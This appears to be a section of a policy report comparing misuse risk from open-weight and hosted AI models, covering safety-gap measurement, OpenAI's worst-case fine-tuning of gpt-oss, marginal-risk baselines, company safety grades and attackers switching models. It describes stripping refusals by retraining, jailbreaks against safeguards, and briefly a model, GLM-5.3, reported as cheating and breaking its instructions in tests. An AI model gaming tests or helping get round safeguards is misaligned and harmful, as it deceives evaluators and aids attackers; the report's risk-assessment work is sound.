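Each model does $15 million of expected harm a year, so a regulator that cared only about outcomes would treat them alike.

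The comparison depends on the 20% figure. If the hosted model's safeguards fail against only 10% of skilled groups, its total falls to $8 million and it is much safer than the open model. If they fail against 30%, its total rises to $22 million and the open model is safer. Companies that sell API access can't determine the true rate, because they know how many accounts they have banned but not how many they have missed.

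The estimate for the open model is also uncertain. A skilled group might retrain it so well that it adds 2% to the group's chance of success instead of 1%, which would raise the total to $25 million. Tse and colleagues want developers to carry this wider uncertainty into later decisions instead of reporting a single figure. A cautious regulator could require the top of each model's range to fall below the limit. An open model would then need a lower central estimate than a hosted one to pass, because its range is wider.

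The formula leaves out accidents, such as bad medical advice, which depend on how many people use a model rather than how many attack it. It also treats each model separately, although an attacker may use several.

### The safety gap

A model's capabilities after its refusals are removed are the easiest part to measure. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) define the "safety gap" as the difference between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They work at FAR.AI, one of the organisations that later tested Inkling for Thinking Machines.

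Ideally, experts would grade a model's answers to dangerous questions, but publishing such a test could help attackers. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore multiply two simpler scores. One is accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions about related science and computing. The other is compliance, the share of harmful requests that the model does not refuse.

The tests covered Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% in the smallest Llama to about 85% in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. Most of the original models complied with fewer than 5% of harmful requests, while the models with their safeguards removed complied with up to 95%.

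To see why the gap grows with size, suppose that every model complies with 4% of requests with refusals in place and 90% without them. The smallest Llama's score rises from 0.02 to 0.50 when refusals are removed, and the largest one's rises from 0.03 to 0.77. The two look almost equally safe with refusals in place, so anyone who tests only those versions will miss most of the difference between them.

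The score is a rough measure. A model with no relevant knowledge that complied with every request would score 0.25, because it could guess a quarter of the multiple-choice answers correctly. A model may also do worse on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones used in their place. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge this. They tested only two families of models, neither of which had safeguards designed to survive retraining.

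A hosted model also has a safety gap, but an attacker must get past its filters and monitoring to reach the model's dangerous capabilities. A fair comparison therefore uses the open model's score without refusals and, for the hosted model, a value between its scores with and without refusals, depending on how often attackers succeed.

Outsiders have trouble getting even those two scores for a hosted model. The Next Web describes a test by the safety nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking and biology tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. That is good evidence about Claude's refusals, but it doesn't show what Claude could do for someone who got past them. Anthropic can find out by testing a version without refusals, and a regulator would need access to such a version to do the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026),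 a survey of problems in AI testing, recommends that comparisons of open and closed models acknowledge that outsiders can't examine both equally well.

### OpenAI's worst-case study

OpenAI had that access to its own models when it retrained gpt-oss to be harmful, in a study before the model's release in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ran the study, which covered biology and hacking. They left out self-improvement, the third danger OpenAI tracks under its framework, because the model was far from a worrying level and a little retraining was unlikely to change that.

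The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill and millions of dollars' worth of computing but lacked the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making it less able. They then trained separate copies to improve at biology and at hacking.

For comparison, they used o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" level in both fields. In biology, they tested a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who had got past its safeguards. They also compared the biology copy with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

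| Test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that biologists rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA, finding errors in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench, explaining failed experiments | Worse | Clearly better |
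| Four tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, on average | About the same | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Worse | Not compared |
| Attacks on five simulated networks, without hints | Both scored 0% | Not compared |

On the long answers, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained copy beat the experts' score of about 20%. The retrained copy still scored below the experts' 54% at finding errors in laboratory instructions. Retraining made little difference to the model's hacking ability. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. A well-funded group could make that many attempts on software it had copied, but doing so on a live system would probably get the group noticed.

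"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" concluded that publishing gpt-oss added little risk. This is more convincing because the researchers retrained only gpt-oss. The other open models would probably have scored higher if they had been retrained too, and gpt-oss might then have added even less risk.

However, the training material was limited and the tools were simple, so a determined group might get more out of the model. Most of the tests used harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and some results had margins of error several points wide.

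The comparison with o3 also leaves out o3's safeguards. The biology tests used a version of o3 without refusals, which in effect set *f* to 100% for both models and compared something close to *u*. But attackers using o3 in ChatGPT had to get past its safeguards first. If these stopped nine attackers in ten, gpt-oss would carry the same risk, other things being equal, only if it added a tenth as much to an attacker's chance of success. The study shows that gpt-oss was no more capable than o3 in most respects, but not that publishing it was as safe as hosting o3, and Wallace and colleagues don't claim that it was.

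### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked outside experts to criticise the method. METR, one of these reviewers, read an early draft, a description of the training material, and transcripts from a trial on o4-mini. It made 17 recommendations and called six urgent.

OpenAI says it adopted nine of the 17 recommendations. METR counts eight as implemented and considers one of the urgent ones only partly addressed. Several changes concerned ProtocolQA, which mattered because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already beaten the experts. OpenAI corrected a version of the test that had made models look better than they were, then retested all the models. It also added training material closer to the test, specified what resources it assumed an attacker had, and published results that distinguished refusals from inability.

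OpenAI didn't adopt four of the six additional tests that METR suggested, or the one safeguard that METR proposed and marked as a low priority. The most important omission was clear criteria for rating a model "High", which METR had requested. OpenAI replied that it decides through "a holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Outsiders can therefore see how gpt-oss compared with o3, but not how close either model came to OpenAI's limit, so a regulator couldn't enforce a common limit with that information.

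The review was also limited in scope. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make in 14 working days, and it did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. OpenAI also did not ask it to consider an actor with more funding than the one in the study. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model extensively for legitimate purposes and publish the result, which an attacker could then build on.

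METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper. METR says it didn't change its conclusions.

### Testing in proportion to the risk

Few developers have followed OpenAI's example. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that existing tests, which developers designed mostly for closed models, don't account for the particular risks of open ones. They propose evaluation practices proportional to those risks. Of the 37 families of open-weight models they reviewed, all released between January 2025 and April 2026, only one met the first four practices on their list, and most met none.

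A study like OpenAI's is expensive, and a university that publishes a small translation model shouldn't have to spend millions of dollars imitating an attacker. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) recommends weighing what a test would reveal against the burden it imposes, and starting with cheap tests that are informative if the model fails them. A model that can't answer simple multiple-choice questions about viruses is unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, so the developer can stop there. If the model does well, the developer moves on to harder tests. Open availability is one of the early signs of risk that can justify starting with a stricter test.

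Even the cheap test has to get around an open model's refusals. If the model does well on that test, the developer would then retrain a copy, as OpenAI did.

Any comparison of safety outcomes across channels would be uncertain. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes how to rigorously estimate the worst that a model could do after realistic tampering as unclear. A developer can show that its own attempt to make a model dangerous failed, but someone else may succeed with a better method a year later. This matters less for a hosted model, because its developer can repeat the test with the new method and withdraw the model if necessary.

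### The case for marginal risk

Because total risk is hard to estimate, many developers estimate only a model's marginal risk, or what it adds to existing dangers. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) give the fullest case for this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An open model may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, for example, but if the same information is on Wikipedia, the model adds little risk. A study that records only the model's answers would attribute to the model a danger that already existed.

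They propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

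Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six were incomplete. They judged that open models at the time added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, since attackers had long had other tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because open image models can run on a phone and let people without special skills make such images of a particular person.

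The first of these verdicts dates from February 2024 and is no longer reliable. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users received the updates. The method allows for this because it includes reassessment as models improve.

Marginal risk also helps with comparisons between channels. Kapoor and colleagues suggest using a hosted release of the same model as the baseline, to isolate the risk that publication would add. They warn against assuming that the hosted version is safe, since its safeguards can fail too. In the invented example, publishing the strong hosted model would raise *f* to 100% for both kinds of attacker. If nothing else changed, the expected harm would rise from $15 million to $120 million a year. This increase is much more useful for deciding whether to publish than a comparison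 with another developer's model.

Kapoor and colleagues don't offer the method as a complete rule for deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't compare the added risk with the benefits of openness, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### When each release becomes the next baseline

An estimate of a model's marginal risk depends on the baseline the developer uses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that AI companies have no common baseline, whereas most mature industries where accidents can kill people judge their systems against fixed criteria. One company may compare its model with a world that has only search engines, and another with the best model available that week, so a "small marginal risk" can mean very different things in their reports.

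The second kind of baseline changes with every release. Suppose, again with invented figures, that open models cause $10 million of expected harm a year, that a developer may publish a new one if it raises the total by no more than 10%, and that a regulator thinks society can tolerate $15 million a year.

| Release | Total expected harm a year | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the start |
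|---|---|---|---|
| First | $11.0 million | 10% | 10% |
| Second | $12.1 million | 10% | 21% |
| Third | $13.3 million | 10% | 33% |
| Fourth | $14.6 million | 10% | 46% |
| Fifth | $16.1 million | 10% | 61% |
| Eighth | $21.4 million | 10% | 114% |

Although each release meets the 10% rule, the fifth takes the total risk past what society can tolerate, and the eighth more than doubles the original risk. If a new leading open model appeared every four months, eight releases would take less than three years. Real models also improve quickly. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of general ability. A developer that compares its model with the best open one will therefore soon be using a much more capable baseline.

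Comparing each open release only with earlier ones can miss risk that builds up in small steps. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparing each open release with the one before as "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning about their own method, saying that developers of open models should also consider absolute risk because a series of small steps could bring open models to a "High" or "Critical" level without any single release standing out.

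A developer may reply that the increase isn't its fault, because a dangerous model is already available and its own adds nothing. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines when this is true. Attackers would have to know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. These conditions often fail when one model is open and the other is hosted. For example, an amateur who can't run a large open model may still be able to use ChatGPT. If OpenAI dropped a safeguard because an open model lacked it, he would get help that he couldn't easily get before.

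OpenAI's framework allows such a step only if the company confirms that the other model is dangerous, judges that overall risk would not rise meaningfully, announces the change, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Even a weak filter would satisfy the last condition if the competitor's model can be downloaded and has no working safeguards.

Williams and colleagues also draw an analogy with a man who worked in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to give him cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say the man would have fallen ill without that mine. Some courts would hold all the owners responsible anyway.

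One remedy is a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. Meta's April framework uses the first kind of baseline. Comparing a model with a world without modern AI gets harder over time, because researchers often measure what a model adds by comparing people who use it with people who don't, and the second group becomes less realistic as AI spreads into search engines and ordinary software.

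A regulator could use the total measured from a fixed date to judge whether society was near its limit, and the marginal figure to judge how much good it would do to stop a particular release. Tse and colleagues similarly want developers to check periodically whether the cumulative growth of ability has changed where the threshold should be. If the total reaches the limit, only improving society's defences can reduce the share that comes from open models already in circulation.

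## Which practices have spread between rivals, and whether gaps undo them

If models already in circulation can bring society close to the most risk it can tolerate, one company's safety practices have limited effect unless its rivals adopt similar ones, because attackers may use the rivals' models instead. So far, rivals have copied written rules and pre-release tests more readily than protections that keep working after release.

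### What rivals have copied

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on evidence available by 3 June 2026. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

Some practices have since reached other companies. DeepSeek, which had no framework according to the index, now has a written rule for deciding when to publish weights. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) assesses an open-weight model under a written framework, partly using outside evaluations. It rates the risk of losing control of the model as "Limited" because people can still audit what the model has done, measure its behaviour before release and intervene. After the weights are released, however, auditing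 and intervention depend on whoever runs each copy.

The table combines the index with releases described in earlier sections. Meta, OpenAI and Google publish some models and keep others closed.

| Practice | Companies known for open-weight models | Companies that keep their best models closed |
|---|---|---|
| Written safety framework | Meta; in June, none at Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI |
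| Tests for dangerous abilities | Meta, Thinking Machines; little from Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind; large gaps at xAI |
| Staged release | Z.ai, for GLM-5.3; planned at Thinking Machines | Anthropic and OpenAI, for their strongest hacking functions |
| Rewards for finding flaws | Meta | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Published whistleblower policy | None of those in the index | Anthropic, OpenAI |
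| Monitoring and bans after release | Only on their own servers | Yes, where the contract allows |

Staged release is the clearest example of a practice that has spread between developers that keep their weights private and those that publish them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* attributes Z.ai's delay in publishing the weights to cybersecurity risk, which is also why Anthropic restricted Mythos. But Anthropic can keep a model restricted for as long as it likes, whereas Z.ai had already planned to publish the weights after two weeks.

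Some practices have hardly spread. None of the nine companies ran a controlled experiment to test whether its flagship model made people better at causing harm, and almost none obtained an independent review of its safety tests. Since the previous edition, in late 2025, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, while Meta's has risen. Two new indicators, on serious incidents and military use, may explain part of the change.

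### How the assessments score companies

Seven experts graded the companies from A to F in six areas, and the institute averaged the results. The index has 37 indicators, but the experts could weigh them as they saw fit, so nobody can calculate exactly how much any one indicator affected a grade.

Only a few indicators clearly favour hosted models. One measures whether a company stops customers from removing safeguards through fine-tuning, which nobody can prevent once a model is downloaded. Others cover marks on AI-generated content, which users of downloaded models can remove, and whether a company publishes the system prompts for its products. Most of the rest, such as those on whistleblowing or testing before release, apply equally to hosted and downloadable models.

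Parts of the index may even favor open models. Its safety benchmarks give a model credit for refusals, even though someone with the weights can remove them. A company that cannot see how people use its model may also have fewer known incidents counted against it.

The index relies mainly on public documents and on what companies report about themselves. Z.ai answered the institute's survey, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not. A company may therefore get a low grade because it does little on safety or because it discloses little about its practices.

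SaferAI, a French nonprofit, judges only companies' written frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who work there, scored 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria for finding, analysing, reducing and governing risks. A company gets 0% on a criterion its framework doesn't mention and 100% for exemplary work, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). In July 2025, SaferAI gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind.

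SaferAI's criteria include containment and continuous monitoring, which gives hosted models some advantage. The criteria also provide no information about a company without a framework.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence but does not grade companies. Zhang notes that it divides risk management into identification, analysis, mitigation and governance, which closely resembles SaferAI's division. This is unsurprising because SaferAI's Malcolm Murray led one of the report's chapters. The Future of Life Institute also used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks. Agreement among the three is therefore weaker support than agreement among unconnected assessors.

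### Channel, country or size

Publishing weights may not explain why the four companies best known for open weights all received a D- or an F, because three of them are Chinese and some are small. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about what Meta earns from advertising in four hours. Z.ai might neglect a practice because it publishes weights, because Chinese law doesn't require it, or because it can't afford the staff.

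None of these explanations fits every company. xAI failed even though it is American and keeps its leading models closed. Mistral, which is French, also failed. Alibaba is far richer than Z.ai but received the same grade. Age doesn't explain the pattern either, since Anthropic is younger than Z.ai.

A country's laws could raise or lower its companies' safety grades. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that Chinese rules on incident reporting and content labels gave Chinese companies stronger baseline accountability than Western ones on some indicators. But a company has less reason to publish its own safety framework if it leaves safety to its government, as the index criticises Z.ai for doing. For the 2026 edition, the institute gave its graders a summary of Chinese law so that they would not judge Chinese companies only by Western practices.

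The index allows a rough test of whether the channel itself is to blame. If it were, open developers should do worst on safeguards that need a server and about as well as other developers on the rest. The grades don't follow this pattern. In risk assessment, which covers tests that any company can run before it publishes weights, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+, and all four open developers got an F. In current harms, which includes fine-tuning protection and marks on content, Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C-, just below OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each got a C.

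Publishing weights therefore doesn't directly explain most of the gap. It may still contribute indirectly, for example if other hosts sell a company's model, so the company earns less and has less to spend on tests.

Trained refusals, which every developer can add, also vary widely among both open and closed models. The benchmark *Boiling the Frog* (2026) tests AI agents over several exchanges. In its scenarios on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, attacks succeeded 30% of the time against Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 and 50% against Z.ai's open GLM 5.1. Among closed models, they succeeded 40% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 100% against Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. These results don't rank the companies, because they mix small, cheap models with larger ones. But they also don't support the idea that Chinese or open models always have weaker refusals before anyone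 alters them.

Testing for dangerous abilities also takes place in China. Chen and colleagues assessed models for hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, using a framework that Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Lab wrote.

A better comparison would follow companies as they change channel. Alibaba has stopped publishing its flagship Qwen weights, while Moonshot still plans to publish Kimi's. Both are subject to Chinese law. If Alibaba now began to publish frameworks and detailed tests while Moonshot did not, the change of channel would be a plausible cause. Researchers would need several such pairs. They would also have to compare how much each company's practices changed, not just how the companies' practices differ, because Alibaba was richer to begin with.

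They could also compare small developers of open models in different countries. Thinking Machines, a young American company, ran such tests on Inkling before publishing it. One company can't establish that nationality matters, but this example shows that a small developer can adopt these practices and still publish weights. Comparing open and closed models from the same company would hold country and size constant, but the open models are usually weaker.

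### How far open models trail

The harm from a gap in adoption depends on what attackers can get from the less protected models. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four months in general ability. For hacking, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that this is down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

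AISI used two kinds of test. In the first, models had five attempts at each of 70 tasks that call for a particular hacking skill. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

The second kind of test asked models to carry out whole attacks on simulated networks. One attack had 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI thinks it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until the eleventh step, then stalled and finished about level with a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks. The networks also had no active defenders, so success there doesn't guarantee success against a well-run company.

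CAISI likewise found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, but that its overall ability was similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. The lag therefore depends on the test as well as the model.

AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that this has now happened. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. They found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced the same ability in Mythos Preview. Simple techniques often got past GLM-5.3's safeguards but failed against the protected Claude models.

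Axios reported that, by Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known software flaws, though it trailed both at exploiting them. Z.ai had trained it specifically for this work. A company that publishes weights can therefore close the gap faster in a dangerous subject by concentrating on it.

### SaferAI's test of refusals

A model can be only a few months behind its rivals in ability and still give an attacker more help than they would. The Next Web, relaying a TechCrunch report, put GLM-5.2 only a few months behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in ability. In SaferAI's test, GLM-5.2 refused nothing, while Opus 4.7 refused too often for SaferAI to finish the hacking tasks.

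The weaker model is therefore more useful to someone who can't get past Claude's safeguards. AISI had a similar experience with open models such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which sometimes refused a task but usually answered after only a few more attempts.

An attacker who does jailbreak Opus 4.7 gets a more capable assistant than GLM-5.2, though Anthropic might ban him along the way.

### When attackers can switch freely

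Suppose 100 people a year try to use AI to break into hospitals, and each picks one model. A strong hosted model without safeguards would raise each person's chance of success by 10 percentage points, causing 10 extra break-ins a year. Safeguards that stopped nine attackers in ten would cut that to one.

Then a rival publishes an equally capable model with refusals that anyone can remove. If switching takes no money or effort, all 100 attackers move to it, and there are 10 extra break-ins again. The company with the hosted model still pays for its filters and inconveniences honest customers, but neither these filters nor stricter ones would prevent any of these attacks.

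An open model can attract attackers even if it is weaker than the hosted model. In the earlier formula, an attacker gains more from the open model if its *u* is larger than the hosted model's *f* × *u*. Here the hosted model gives him 0.1 × 10 = 1 percentage point, so he gains more by switching to any open model that adds more than that. The better the hosted model's safeguards work, the weaker an open model can be and still be his best choice.

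### When delay, cost and lower ability hold attackers back

Now suppose the open model lags behind and adds only 4 percentage points. Half the attackers can't run it or don't know how to remove its refusals, and the other half switch to it.

| Situation | Attackers on the hosted model | Attackers on the open model | Extra break-ins a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards on either model | 100 | 0 | 10 |
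| Equally good safeguards on both | 100 | 0 | 1 |
| Free switching to an equally capable open model | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| Difficult switching to a weaker open model | 50 | 50 | 2.5 |

With difficult switching, the hosted company's safeguards still prevent 7.5 of the 10 break-ins, compared with nine if its rival had equally good safeguards.

This advantage shrinks as the open model catches up. If the open model also added 10 percentage points, the total would rise to 5.5. But if hospitals had used the delay to make repairs that halved every attacker's chance of success, the total would be 2.75, hardly more than before. Fasano and colleagues say that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This figure doesn't show how many systems became safer before GLM-5.3 arrived, because defenders still had to repair the vulnerabilities they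 found.

The price of using an open model is unlikely to deter attackers. AISI estimates that a long run on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. But these estimates use the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who buys from Z.ai or DeepSeek gives that company a chance to notice them, and running a large model privately takes expensive hardware, or rented machines and the skill to set them up.

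Lower ability matters more, though less than it did a few months ago. GLM-5.2 stalled about a third of the way through AISI's simulated attack. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the newer GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular. In separate tests, GLM-5.3 broke its instructions, so some of its scores may overstate its skill.

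A well-equipped hacking group is therefore probably close to the first case, while an amateur is closer to the second unless a lenient hosting company runs an altered model for him.

### What attackers have done so far

The public evidence on attackers switching models to get around one company's safeguards consists mostly of individual cases. In the clearest one, a covert platform that gave life scientists access to Claude sent the prompts Claude would refuse to a competitor's model and kept using Claude for other work.

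Among users whom a developer turns away, people making synthetic child sexual abuse material can switch most easily, because the altered open image models they use are good enough for the purpose and run on cheap hardware. CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model, but that case is less informative because nobody has said whether another company had turned them away.

Hugging Face was defending itself, but its switch to GLM-5.2 in the middle of an investigation showed how quickly a skilled team can move.

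Other people stayed with hosted models despite the obstacles. GTG-1002 used Claude for its spying in 2025, when open models were further behind. The researcher planning bird flu experiments settled for Anthropic's weakest models after filters blocked the stronger ones. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened a second ChatGPT account.

Such cases probably make switching look rarer than it is, because OpenAI and Anthropic can't observe people who have moved to a private copy of GLM-5.3. Hosting companies could help measure switching by checking how many of their new customers match accounts that OpenAI or Anthropic recently banned. That would still miss people who run models on their own machines, though investigators might find some of them through criminal forums or seized computers.

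### Safeguards that depend on competitors

Gaps can also weaken safeguards even when no attacker switches to a less protected model, because careful companies watch their rivals. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause if their models became too dangerous, and that some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. One of its reviewers warned that such conditions encourage a race to the bottom.

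In the example with difficult switching, the hosted company's safeguards still prevent break-ins after half the attackers have left. If the company removed the safeguards as pointless, the 50 attackers who couldn't use the open model would get the stronger model's full help, and the other 50 would have good reason to come back for it. Extra break-ins would rise from 2.5 a year to 10.
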